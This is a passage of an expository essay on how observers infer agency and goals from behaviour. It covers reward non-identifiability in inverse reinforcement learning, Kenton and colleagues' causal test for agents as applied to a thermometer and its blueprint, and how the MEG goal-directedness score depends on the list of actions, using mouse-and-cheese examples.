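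Many researchers now assume that the agent is noisily rational, which means that it chooses better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. Under this assumption a zero reward predicts random behaviour, so it no longer fits everything. But many other rewards still fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them, which without its time indices is

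r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the system takes action a in state s, s′ is the next state, E is an average over possible next states, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The observer can choose any function ν. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it, so the goal of doing whatever the system already does fits again.

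More data of the same kind can't help, because the data would look the same under any of these rewards, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and finds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for situations that never arise.

Researchers get further by adding assumptions or changing the environment. The 2025 paper, for example, assumes that the reward is zero almost everywhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that watching the system in sufficiently different environments yields a reward that works in new ones, even if other rewards also fit. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that roughly preserves how players respond to one another, but finds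 that even this can be impossible when the players' policies never vary.

This ambiguity does little harm to an agency verdict, since the system may count as an agent under all the rewards that fit. A more serious problem appears when the observer doesn't know how well the system plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward and a planner, where a planner is any function that turns rewards into policies. They assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation. Even so, a mouse that always goes towards the smell of cheese could be any of the following:

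- a mouse that wants nothing, with a planner that sends it towards the smell whatever the reward;
- a mouse that wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and plans perfectly;
- a mouse that wants to avoid exactly those moves, and always picks the worst option.

The mouse that wants nothing is a device in all but name.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Any complete explanation of the mouse must contain enough information to generate its policy, and in any language that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable, a few more instructions turn the policy into any of these three explanations. All three are therefore within a few bits of the shortest explanation possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner turns a mouse that likes cheese into one that hates cheese and plans so badly that it always gets some, and the two descriptions are almost equally long. A penalty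 for running time doesn't help much either, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself, and the other two explanations can be nearly as fast if the planner may read the program that calculates the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They label this a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case, because a long explanation can still be the shortest available. If human behaviour really does come from goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program that produces it may include both. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program and a little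 more.

But this objection gives the sensible explanation an advantage of only a few bits. A lead of 10 bits would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. More data would never change those odds, because the explanations agree about every move, but using a different language to measure simplicity could reverse the odds.

The 2018 test has the same problem, as shown by the thermostat whose 100 correct responses favoured "agent". Because the test allows any error rate, the hypothesis that the thermostat aims to keep the room warm and never errs explains the responses exactly as well as the hypothesis that it aims to keep the room cool and always errs. The observer is fairly confident that the thermostat has a goal but cannot tell which. Ruling out error rates above one half would solve this, but no observation of the thermostat could justify doing so.

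Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions, and infer that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. They also describe a case in which evidence other than behaviour could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her move, but somebody who could read the algorithm in her head would see whether it makes her call when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That person would still have to know that the part labelled "probability of winning" represents her probability of winning.

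## A thermometer and its blueprint: the choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues need no prior for their test. They change what a system's actions do and watch whether its policy changes. But the observer still has to choose the variables, and the same thermometer can be a decision, a goal or neither, depending on which other variables are included.

### Rules as variables

The test treats the rule behind each variable as another variable, called its mechanism. In the example of the mouse in a row of three squares, Kenton and colleagues use three variables for each run, which are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in and whether it gets the cheese. The mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way in a quarter of the runs, and the cheese is on the right in nine runs out of ten. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the square is the chance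 of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese lies on each side.

Changing a mechanism affects every run, unlike lifting the mouse into another square. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, the mouse can learn to aim left. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter waits for the learning to settle and then watches many runs (strictly, infinitely many).

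To test whether one mechanism responds to another, the experimenter changes the second, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the first changes. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese. In a chain of ordinary physical causes, no mechanism responds to any other, so the test finds no agents.

### How the test identifies a goal

A response doesn't reveal a goal by itself. The mouse adapts to the ice only because the ice affects whether it eats. Kenton and colleagues therefore single out some responses as terminal, using two further interventions:

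- The experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the variable whose mechanism changed. A terminal response survives this. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it ate, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so that response is not terminal. Nothing in the model lies downstream of eating, so the response to the cheese survives.
- The experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the variable that responds. A terminal response disappears. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved.

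In the diagram of the system, a terminal edge, which is an arrow from one mechanism to another, represents each terminal response. The variable at the responding end is a decision variable, and the variable it responds to is a utility variable. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, eating is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

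- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents choose the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Nothing except a decision adapts for the sake of its effects.
- The experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

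The procedure can give wrong results when the first assumption fails. It identifies a human and a robot that share a utility as a single agent, and it fails to detect an agent whose choice affects its own utility only through another agent's response. The assumption about best policies is the least realistic, since no real mouse adapts perfectly to every change in its surroundings.

The theorem guarantees the right labels for the variables on the observer's list, but is silent about which variables belong there.

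### Three models of one thermometer

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint (B), the thermometer that a workshop builds from it (T) and whether the thermometer's readings are correct (C). For example, suppose the designer can send the workshop either drawing 1, from which it builds a Celsius thermometer, or drawing 2, from which it builds a Fahrenheit thermometer. The readings are correct if the thermometer uses the same scale as its buyers. The buyers use Celsius, so the designer sends drawing 1.

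The table shows what three observers find if one models all three variables, one leaves out the blueprint and one leaves out correctness.

| Variables | Change | Response | After cutting off what is downstream of the changed variable | After cutting off what is downstream of the responding variable | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, T, C | Buyers switch to Fahrenheit | Designer sends drawing 2 | Nothing to cut, so the response survives | Workshop ignores the drawing, and the response disappears | B is a decision, C is a utility |
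| B, T, C | Workshop swaps the meanings of the drawings | Designer sends drawing 2 | Any thermometer counts as correct, and the response disappears | Not needed | None |
| T, C | Buyers switch to Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit thermometers appear | Nothing to cut, so the response survives | Any thermometer counts as correct, and the response disappears | T is a decision, C is a utility |
| B, T | Workshop swaps the meanings of the drawings | Designer sends drawing 2 | Nothing to cut, so the response survives | Workshop ignores the drawing, and the response disappears | B is a decision, T is a utility |

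Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction between the full model and the one without the blueprint, because the mechanism of T differs between them. In the full model, it is the workshop's rule for turning drawings into thermometers, which doesn't respond to the buyers. Without the blueprint, it is how often each kind of thermometer gets built. That depends on the designer as well as the workshop, so it does respond to the buyers. Calling T a decision means that somebody's choice shows up at that point in the model, not that the thermometer decides anything.

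This explanation doesn't work for the model without correctness. In both models, the mechanism of T is the workshop's rule for turning drawings into thermometers, and the designer responds to it, but the response is terminal only in the model without correctness. Kenton and colleagues defend the label by appealing to ordinary speech, in which we might well say that a designer chooses a blueprint in order to get the right kind of thermometer. But they also describe terminal edges as showing what an agent cares about for its own sake, and this designer doesn't care about Celsius thermometers in that way. An observer using this model can't discover that, because the necessary experiment requires a variable the model leaves out.

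A utility variable is therefore one that the agent doesn't value merely as a means to something else on the list. If an observer added the designer's pay to the full model, correctness might turn out to be a means too.

All three models still contain exactly one agent, and anyone who has the full model can work out what the two smaller ones will show. In the introduction, Dennett objected that no rule converts "agent" into "device" as a formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit. Here there is such a rule, but it works only from the full model to the smaller ones, which don't contain enough information to reconstruct the full one. The verdict about agency still depends on the choice of variables. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, which Abel and colleagues quote, Kenton and colleagues call the discovery of an agent "relative to a frame".

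### Before and after training

Leaving out the blueprint made the designer part of the thermometer's mechanism. An observer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to count training as part of a trained system.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning program replaces the mouse, with the same ice and cheese. It learns to aim right, which gets it the cheese in 70% of runs. Then training ends, which freezes its policy. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the program keeps aiming right and gets the cheese in 30% of runs. With retraining, it would learn to aim left and get back to 70%. This is why finished programs generally fail the test while the training process passes.

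The experimenter moves the cheese in the same way in both cases, but in one case the system has already settled on a policy and in the other it has not. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a model's predictions are unclear unless the modeller specifies which real actions correspond to its interventions. "Move the cheese" is an example, because the prediction depends on whether the system is retrained afterwards.

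Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. It is hard to decide how much of the process to include. If nails were different, toolmakers would make different hammers, so a hammer together with its makers passes the test. Nearly all artefacts would count as agents on this basis, but most finished programs fail the test without their creators. When a system passes only with its creators included, the verdict may reflect the creators more than the system.

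A thermostat, however, needs only one more rule to pass without its engineers: if the room gets colder while the heater is on, reverse the switch. This rule is as fixed as the rest of the thermostat, but it lets the thermostat adapt to a heater that cools.

### A language model with fixed weights

A language model in use resembles a frozen policy because its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, usually no longer change. But its context, the text it takes as input, can include the results of its earlier actions, and the model can change what it does in response.

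Kenton and colleagues don't discuss language models, but they discuss a simpler program that learns while its code stays the same. The program repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, and its past winnings influence its next choice. If the observer models every round separately, the early winnings are ordinary causes of later choices. They instead drop the early rounds and merge the mechanisms of the different rounds, which leaves one choice and one reward. The rule for choosing then responds to how the machines pay out, so the test labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility. The program passes because the observer has counted the program's record of past rounds as part of its policy rather than its input.

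An observer of a language model has the same choice. If the whole context counts as input, the policy is the rule from contexts to outputs. The weights fix this rule, so the experimenter cannot alter it by changing the world, and the model fails. If the earlier context counts as part of the policy, the policy is what the model does at a given step, and the model can adapt. For example, a model might have two search tools, only one of which finds useful documents. If the experimenter swaps them halfway through a task and the model starts to use the other tool, its policy has changed in this second sense. The experimenter can then make both tools return the same documents and check that the model's choice of tool no longer responds to changes in how useful those documents are.

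A good reason to prefer the second description is that human beings may also fail the test if an observer counts a system's entire history as input. A person's choices could be a fixed function of their constitution at birth and everything that has happened to them since. Kenton and colleagues consider human beings perhaps the clearest example of agents, and note how easy it is to tell a person that an action's consequences have changed. It is just as easy to tell a language model. An observer who wants human beings to pass the test should therefore accept adaptation within a context too.

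A language model would still pass only for some changes. It could discover within a few calls that two tools had been swapped, but it would need thousands of calls to notice that a tool's failure rate had risen from 10% to 12%. If the context ends before then and the model keeps no notes, it has to start again. For changes like this, only retraining would help, as with the frozen policy. The theorem assumes agents that adapt to every change. A list of the changes a real system adapts to is therefore more informative than a yes or no on the test.

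### Where the learner ends

The boundary of a learning system can also be unclear at a single moment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, describes programs that learn to play Atari video games. The game produces a detailed image, a processing step shrinks it, and a neural network estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. The shrinking step can count as part of the game or as part of the program. The program behaves the same either way, but the correct values for the network to learn generally differ, because situations that are distinct on the full screen can look the same in the smaller image.

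The smallest example in the paper has only one possible action. The learner is in situation A half the time, where the action earns 1 point, and in situation B the other half, where it earns nothing. The learner cannot tell A from B and always predicts half a point. Every prediction is off by half a point if the observer treats A and B as separate situations, but exactly right if the observer treats them as one situation with a random reward.

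This changes what a standard theorem can promise. With unlimited data and only one action, it guarantees the learner an average reward of at least

best possible average reward − 2 × √(mean squared error of the best available prediction).

If A and B are one situation, the guarantee is 0.5. If they are separate, it is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative. The learner earns an average of 0.5 in either case.

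Passive observation may never reveal which description is right. Jiang proves that for any fixed sample size, there are cases in which no method can tell much better than chance whether the rewards are random or depend on differences between situations. An experimenter who can return the system to exactly the same situation can find out by checking whether the reward is the same every time. But what counts as the same situation also depends on the boundary. Restoring the computer's entire memory also restores its random-number generator, so the game plays out the same way, whereas replaying the same screens and moves may lead to a different outcome.

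Even the best policy can depend on the boundary. In a slightly simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a game ends in one of two rooms, each with two doors. The prize is behind the left door in one room and the right door in the other. Through its earlier moves, the player can raise the chance of reaching the left-door room from 50% to as much as 100%. A player who can't tell the rooms apart should try to reach that room and then choose the left door. A player who can tell them apart can always win, so its earlier moves don't matter. Jiang uses the example to show that a learner who can't tell the rooms apart may learn nothing from watching an expert who can.

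The example also matters for tests that measure how well a goal explains behaviour. If the player carefully heads for the left-door room, its moves will look pointless to an observer who assumes it can tell the rooms apart, but well chosen to one who assumes it can't. An experimenter can settle this disagreement by putting the player in each room and seeing whether it chooses different doors. In the Atari case, no experiment could show whether the shrinking step belongs to the game or to the program, because both descriptions are accurate.

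Some quantities don't depend on the boundary. Anyone can measure the average reward of a fixed policy by running it many times, without deciding where the program ends. Jiang shows that some useful guarantees can also do without the boundary, but doesn't recommend giving up analyses that depend on it, which are often mathematically easier. Similarly, the models with and without the blueprint both predict that the thermometer's readings will still be correct after the buyers switch to Fahrenheit and the designer adapts. The models differ only in which variable is called the decision.

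### Better and worse variables

Kenton and colleagues advise that variables, besides being measurable and settable, should stand for things that matter, either because an agent can use them to influence something or because they are valuable in themselves. They also say that a variable's values should cover every case without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. McDonald argues in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that interventionism, which explains causation in terms of what would happen under interventions, already presupposes that a variable's values cover every case without overlapping.

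Even a variable that is easy to measure may be unsuitable. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which patients with medium total cholesterol are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than those with high total cholesterol. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Since the same total can come from different mixtures of the two, lowering total cholesterol from high to medium isn't a single intervention, and the trial doesn't reveal the effect of total cholesterol.

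The same ambiguity could spoil an agency test. Suppose an experimenter asks whether a patient who wants to avoid heart disease would eat less of a food on learning that it raises total cholesterol. The patient should eat less if the food raises LDL but might eat more if it raises HDL, so the question has no single answer.

Dong accepts that total cholesterol may be suitable for studying other health outcomes, and so does not conclude that researchers should abandon it. Whether to use a variable depends on the effect under study and the evidence available. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) add that badly defined variables can lead standard methods to mistaken causal conclusions, and propose a statistical method that could help detect such variables from the data.

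Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, doubts that interventionism has enough constraints of this kind. She criticises the philosopher James Woodward's version, which some have used to argue that the relatively abstract explanations of biology, psychology and economics are sometimes the best available. She argues that, without effective limits on the choice of variables, the theory either cannot favour abstract explanations or favours them too much. Explanations in terms of goals are also abstract, so her objection is a problem for anyone who hopes interventionism alone will pick out the right variables for an agency test.

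The hardest cases involve two lists of variables that carry the same information. Peter Spirtes showed that two such lists can describe the same causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear models in general and asks how far interventions or a preference for simplicity can help to choose between the lists. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented colour, which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then.

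In the thermometer example, a translation of this kind can make the agent disappear. In the model that contains only the blueprint and the thermometer, with buyers who always use Celsius, we can replace the thermometer with a variable called compliance. This variable records whether the workshop built what its usual rule prescribes. When the workshop complies, drawing 1 leads to a Celsius thermometer and drawing 2 to a Fahrenheit one; when it doesn't, the scales are swapped. Anyone who knows the drawing can therefore work out the thermometer's scale from compliance, and vice versa.

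When the workshop swaps the meanings of the drawings, compliance changes from "always" to "never", and the designer switches to drawing 2. This response would be terminal only if it disappeared once the drawing had no effect on compliance. But the drawing already has no effect, since compliance is "always" before the swap and "never" after it, whichever drawing the designer sends. The response therefore isn't terminal, and the test finds no decision, utility or agent, even though the designer and the workshop have done exactly what they did before.

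Most of the criteria don't rule out compliance. An observer can measure it, and can set it by repainting the finished thermometer. Its two values are exhaustive and exclusive, and either can occur with either drawing. Janzing and Garrido Mejia, who discuss how to define a system's variables, note that an action can count as an intervention on a variable only if it affects nothing except that variable and things downstream of it. Sending a different drawing and repainting the thermometer both meet this condition under either list. The advice to choose variables that matter might exclude compliance, but only for an observer who already knew what the designer wanted, which is what the test is supposed to reveal.

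However, Kenton and colleagues prove that their two kinds of diagram, one showing mechanisms and the other showing agents, can be translated into each other and back without loss if, among other conditions, every mechanism that responds to another has at least one terminal response. The model with compliance breaks this condition, because the designer's response to the workshop isn't terminal. An observer who noticed this would have reason to suspect that something was missing from the model. Adding correctness makes the blueprint a decision again.

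All three of the original thermometer models meet the condition, so an observer has to choose between them on other grounds. The observer's purpose often settles the choice. A manager who wants to know how the designer will react to a change in the workshop needs to include the blueprint, while a shopkeeper who only wants to know whether the factory will keep up with the buyers can leave it out.

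## A mouse and some cheese: the list of actions

A verdict can also depend on how the observer lists the actions a system could have taken. Under MacDermott and colleagues' score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the same mouse can look aimless or purposeful depending on that list.

### From behaviour to a score

MacDermott and colleagues start with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

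The observer first picks a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Many policies may achieve the same expected utility, so for each level the observer keeps only the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. The observer then finds which of these policies best predicts the mouse's moves, and compares the prediction with uniform chance:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

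Here π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows it. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information each decision can depend on, |dom(D)| is the number of actions on the list, and π′ ranges over the policies the observer kept.

For a single decision, these policies have the Boltzmann form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β rises, better actions become more likely, and when β is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones.

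For the 80% mouse, the best fit is β = log 2, which predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 under uniform chance, so it scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Utility functions have no natural unit, so MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score that stays the same when the observer rescales the utility or adds a constant to it. MEG has this property because doubling the utility halves the best-fitting β, so the prediction doesn't change. If the observer fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse would score 0.57 for the original utility and 0.67 for the doubled one.

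The score is never negative, and it can't exceed the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it follows a uniquely optimal policy or a uniquely worst one. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time therefore also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

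### Two ways of going right

To illustrate how the list of actions matters, suppose we vary this example so that the cheese is always on the right and the mouse flips a coin to decide which way to go. If the observer lists two actions, left and right, the mouse behaves exactly like uniform chance and scores 0.

Suppose a second observer notices that the mouse sometimes walks to the right and sometimes hops, and that both get it the cheese. This observer lists three actions: go left, walk right and hop right. The mouse goes left half the time and takes each of the other two actions a quarter of the time. The best-fitting prediction matches these frequencies exactly and has an entropy of 1.5 log 2, so the score is log 3 − 1.5 log 2, or about 0.059. The best-fitting β is negative, so the mouse seems to be avoiding the cheese.

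A second mouse chooses uniformly among the three actions, so it scores 0 on the longer list. On the shorter list, it goes right two thirds of the time and scores about 0.057 for seeking the cheese. Each observer therefore considers a different mouse aimless.

The table gives the scores for five mice. "Seeking" and "avoiding" indicate whether the mouse does better or worse than uniform chance.

| How often the mouse goes right | Score with left and right | Score with left, walk right and hop right |
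|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.693, avoiding | 1.099, avoiding |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.059, avoiding |
| 3/5 | 0.020, seeking | 0.010, avoiding |
| 2/3 | 0.057, seeking | 0 |
| Always | 0.693, seeking | 0.405, seeking |

In this example the score depends on only two numbers. If r is how often the mouse gets the cheese and b is the share of listed actions that lead to the cheese, the score is

r log(r/b) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − b)),

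which is zero when r equals b. Splitting "right" in two raises b from 1/2 to 2/3 and has no effect on r. The mouse's preference between walking and hopping makes no difference either, since both get it the cheese and the prediction treats them alike.

Longer lists have larger effects. With 14 ways of going right, the coin-flipping mouse scores 0.695 for avoiding the cheese. A mouse that never goes near the cheese scores slightly less than that on the two-action list. Dividing each score by its upper bound wouldn't solve the problem, because a score of 0 would still be 0.

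MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on whether a decision variable has two values or many, though they don't work through an example. They advise treating MEG as a measure of how much evidence a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence does not mean the system has no goals.

This disagreement is more like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit than the disagreements about the thermometer were. Anyone who knows the two values of b, and whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding, can convert between scores on the two lists. The observers agree about how often the mouse goes right and about what to expect from it in future. They differ only over where to put the zero, so watching the mouse for longer can't settle their disagreement.

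A reason to prefer one of the lists would have to come from somewhere else. A robot with a fixed set of commands at least has a list to start from, although two of the commands may do the same thing. A mouse has no such list, and its movements vary continuously.

### When splitting is harmless

The score stays the same if the observer splits every action into the same number of equally good copies. With k copies, the predicted probability of each action and its probability under uniform chance both fall by a factor of k, so the changes cancel. If the second observer had also distinguished walking left from hopping left, every score in the right-hand column would have matched the one beside it.

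Moving the cheese also helps. In the original example, where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, any mouse that ignores the smell gets it half the time. Choosing uniformly at random from the list of actions also gets it half the time, however many ways of going right the list includes. Both of the mice that caused the disagreement therefore score 0 on both lists. Splitting "right" still raises the 80% mouse's score slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. The remedy works only for the goal of getting the cheese. If the observer asks whether the mouse wants to be on the right, the score again depends on how the list divides "right".

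Splitting an action can be worthwhile when its versions have different effects. If hopping wakes the cat and walking doesn't, a mouse that always walks avoids a mistake that the two-action list can't show. "Go right" would then have no single effect, much as the effect of lowering total cholesterol depends on which kind is lowered.

### Merging and dropping time steps

The same problem arises when the observer divides time into steps. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a row of five squares and flips a coin at each of two steps to choose its direction. It scores 0, and it also scores 0 if the observer merges the steps into one decision with four actions (left twice, left then right, right then left, and right twice), because the list still includes every sequence.

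But an observer who looks only at every second step sees the mouse two squares to the left, two squares to the right or back where it started. The obvious list then has three actions, including "stay". Since the mouse stays half the time instead of a third, it scores 0.059 for wanting to stay where it is.

Finer time steps can also make behaviour score as goal-directed. Suppose a mouse flips a coin once a second and runs in the chosen direction until the second is up. With one step per second, it scores 0 for any goal. With two steps per second, a mouse choosing uniformly at random at each step would end the second back where it started half the time, but this mouse never turns round between flips. Over a single second, it therefore scores 0.69 for wanting to get away from its starting point.

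The total also depends on how many decisions the observer counts. A mouse that must make two correct moves to reach the cheese, and always makes them, scores 1.39. If the observer treats one of those moves as part of the environment instead of a decision, the score falls to 0.69. Dividing by the number of decisions would correct for this, but wouldn't help with the mouse that keeps running for a whole second.

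### Choosing another baseline

Economists know the problem of duplicate options as the red bus/blue bus problem. If commuters are split evenly between cars and red buses, painting half the buses blue shouldn't reduce the number who drive. The Boltzmann formula implies that it would, because it treats the blue bus as a third independent option. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%.

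People don't seem to choose this way. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to pick a route around it. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, both similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann formula predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The paper's own model, which gives a route less weight the more it resembles the others, predicted 47.5%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the result. The second group had only 37 people, though, so the experiment is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the new model.

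MEG uses uniform chance as a benchmark and doesn't need the mouse to choose as a commuter would, but the remedies for duplicate options can be adapted to it. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) studies learning programs that receive a bonus for acting randomly, and so favour states that many actions lead to. It proposes rewarding randomness in the next state instead of in the action. When actions have predictable results, this amounts to merging all the actions that lead to the same state.

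Merging actions that lead to the same state would return the coin-flipping mouse to a score of 0, because walking right and hopping right both lead to the right-hand square. But the observer has to decide what counts as the same state. If the state includes how tired the mouse is, hopping and walking may lead to different states, and the mouse has three actions again. Merging therefore removes the score's dependence on the list of actions but makes it depend more on the list of variables.

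Pitis discusses two other remedies. The first groups similar actions and models the choice of group separately. The second replaces uniform chance with a reference policy, which assigns a probability to each action before the goal has any influence. If the reference policy assigns 1/2 to "left" and 1/4 to each way of going right, the coin-flipping mouse scores 0 on either list. MEG needs no explicit prior over goals, but uniform chance serves as a prior over actions, and a reference policy makes that choice explicit.

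An experimenter could measure a reference policy instead of choosing one, by removing the cheese and recording what the mouse does. If the mouse still goes left half the time, the cheese has made no difference, whichever list of actions the observer uses. This seems the most promising remedy, but the score would then measure how the mouse responds to cheese, which is a different question and closer to what Kenton and colleagues test. A mouse that always runs right, with or without cheese, would score 0 instead of the 0.69 it scores under the original measure.

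Several other measures share the problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the system's capabilities − random performance).

This score is negative for a system that does worse than chance and, unlike MEG, distinguishes unwillingness from inability. But random performance still means choosing uniformly from the list of actions. If the coin-flipping mouse is able to go right every time, it scores 0 on the two-action list and −0.5 on the three-action list. A mouse that always goes right scores 1 on both, so changing the list moves only the zero point.

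Everitt and colleagues avoid the worst of this by choosing a sensible grain. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using commands to measure and stack them. The random baseline is the height of two blocks picked at random. They could also have applied the definition by choosing uniformly among the individual commands, but a program that did so might take many measurements before it built anything.

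Splitting an action also changes the baseline in Xu and Rivera's measure, which divides a policy's probability under random rewards by its probability among random policies. Suppose each end of the mouse's row is equally likely to have the higher reward. If the list has two actions, always going left and always going right both get a ratio of 1. If it has two ways of going right, the ratio is 1.5 for always going left and 0.75 for always going right.

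How much random actions achieve also varies between environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) rejects random performance as a reference value because an agent acting at random in the video game Minecraft would hardly affect the world, but random actions could be disastrous in other environments.

### Which goal to score

The observer must also choose a goal. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer name a set of target variables instead, and they take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three possibilities to check: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care.

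The choice of target can change the score from the maximum to zero. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, which is on the left half the time. The mouse scores 0.69 if the target is getting the cheese, or if the target includes both the mouse's position and the cheese's location. It scores 0 if the target is only its final position, because it ends up on each side equally often and no fixed preference for one side predicts its moves. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness can be fully measured only if the targets include the instruction.

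They also prove a result that limits how far ahead an observer must look. If the decisions can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, and those variables contain everything relevant to the target, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. This is because the observer can assign each intermediate state the average utility it leads to and still make the same predictions. Under these conditions, a system that is goal-directed towards next week's events must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. The mouse's position doesn't meet the second condition, since whether the mouse eats also depends on where the cheese is.

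At the other extreme, if the target is the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because the system can be assigned the familiar goal of doing whatever it already does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out of the target, and note that scoring a language model for its goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

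Their experiments show how much the scores for a broad goal and a narrow one can differ. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares, an agent tries to reach the top right corner without being blown off a cliff along the top row. They widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored the best policy each time. Measured against the true goal, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence of trying. But when they used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a goal narrower than the true one predicted this better.

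The search doesn't always find the best utility function. With one goal square, it produced an average of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search gives only a lower bound.

The assumed pattern of mistakes matters too. They also tested policies that made random moves at varying rates. When one move in ten was random, the environment's reward scored only 2.4, whereas the best-fitting utility function scored 26.1. This is probably because the Boltzmann formula makes worse mistakes less likely, and random moves next to a cliff don't follow that pattern. Orseau and colleagues treat all errors in a given situation as equally likely, which would suit these policies better.

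### No cheese, a black hole and "this cheese"

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they test the definition on some odd cases. In the first, the grid contains no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. They conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

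MEG already covers this case. If nothing the mouse does affects the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy picks each action with equal probability. That is the only prediction available, so every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so technically all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, since an empty grid provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

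In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The answer still applies, although Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure of this because the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. The published theorem covers only cases where no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, but its proof relies on all policies having the same expected utility, which is also true here. The mouse scores 0 for ending up in the black hole, but it could still score above 0 for taking the scenic route if the observer makes the route a target.

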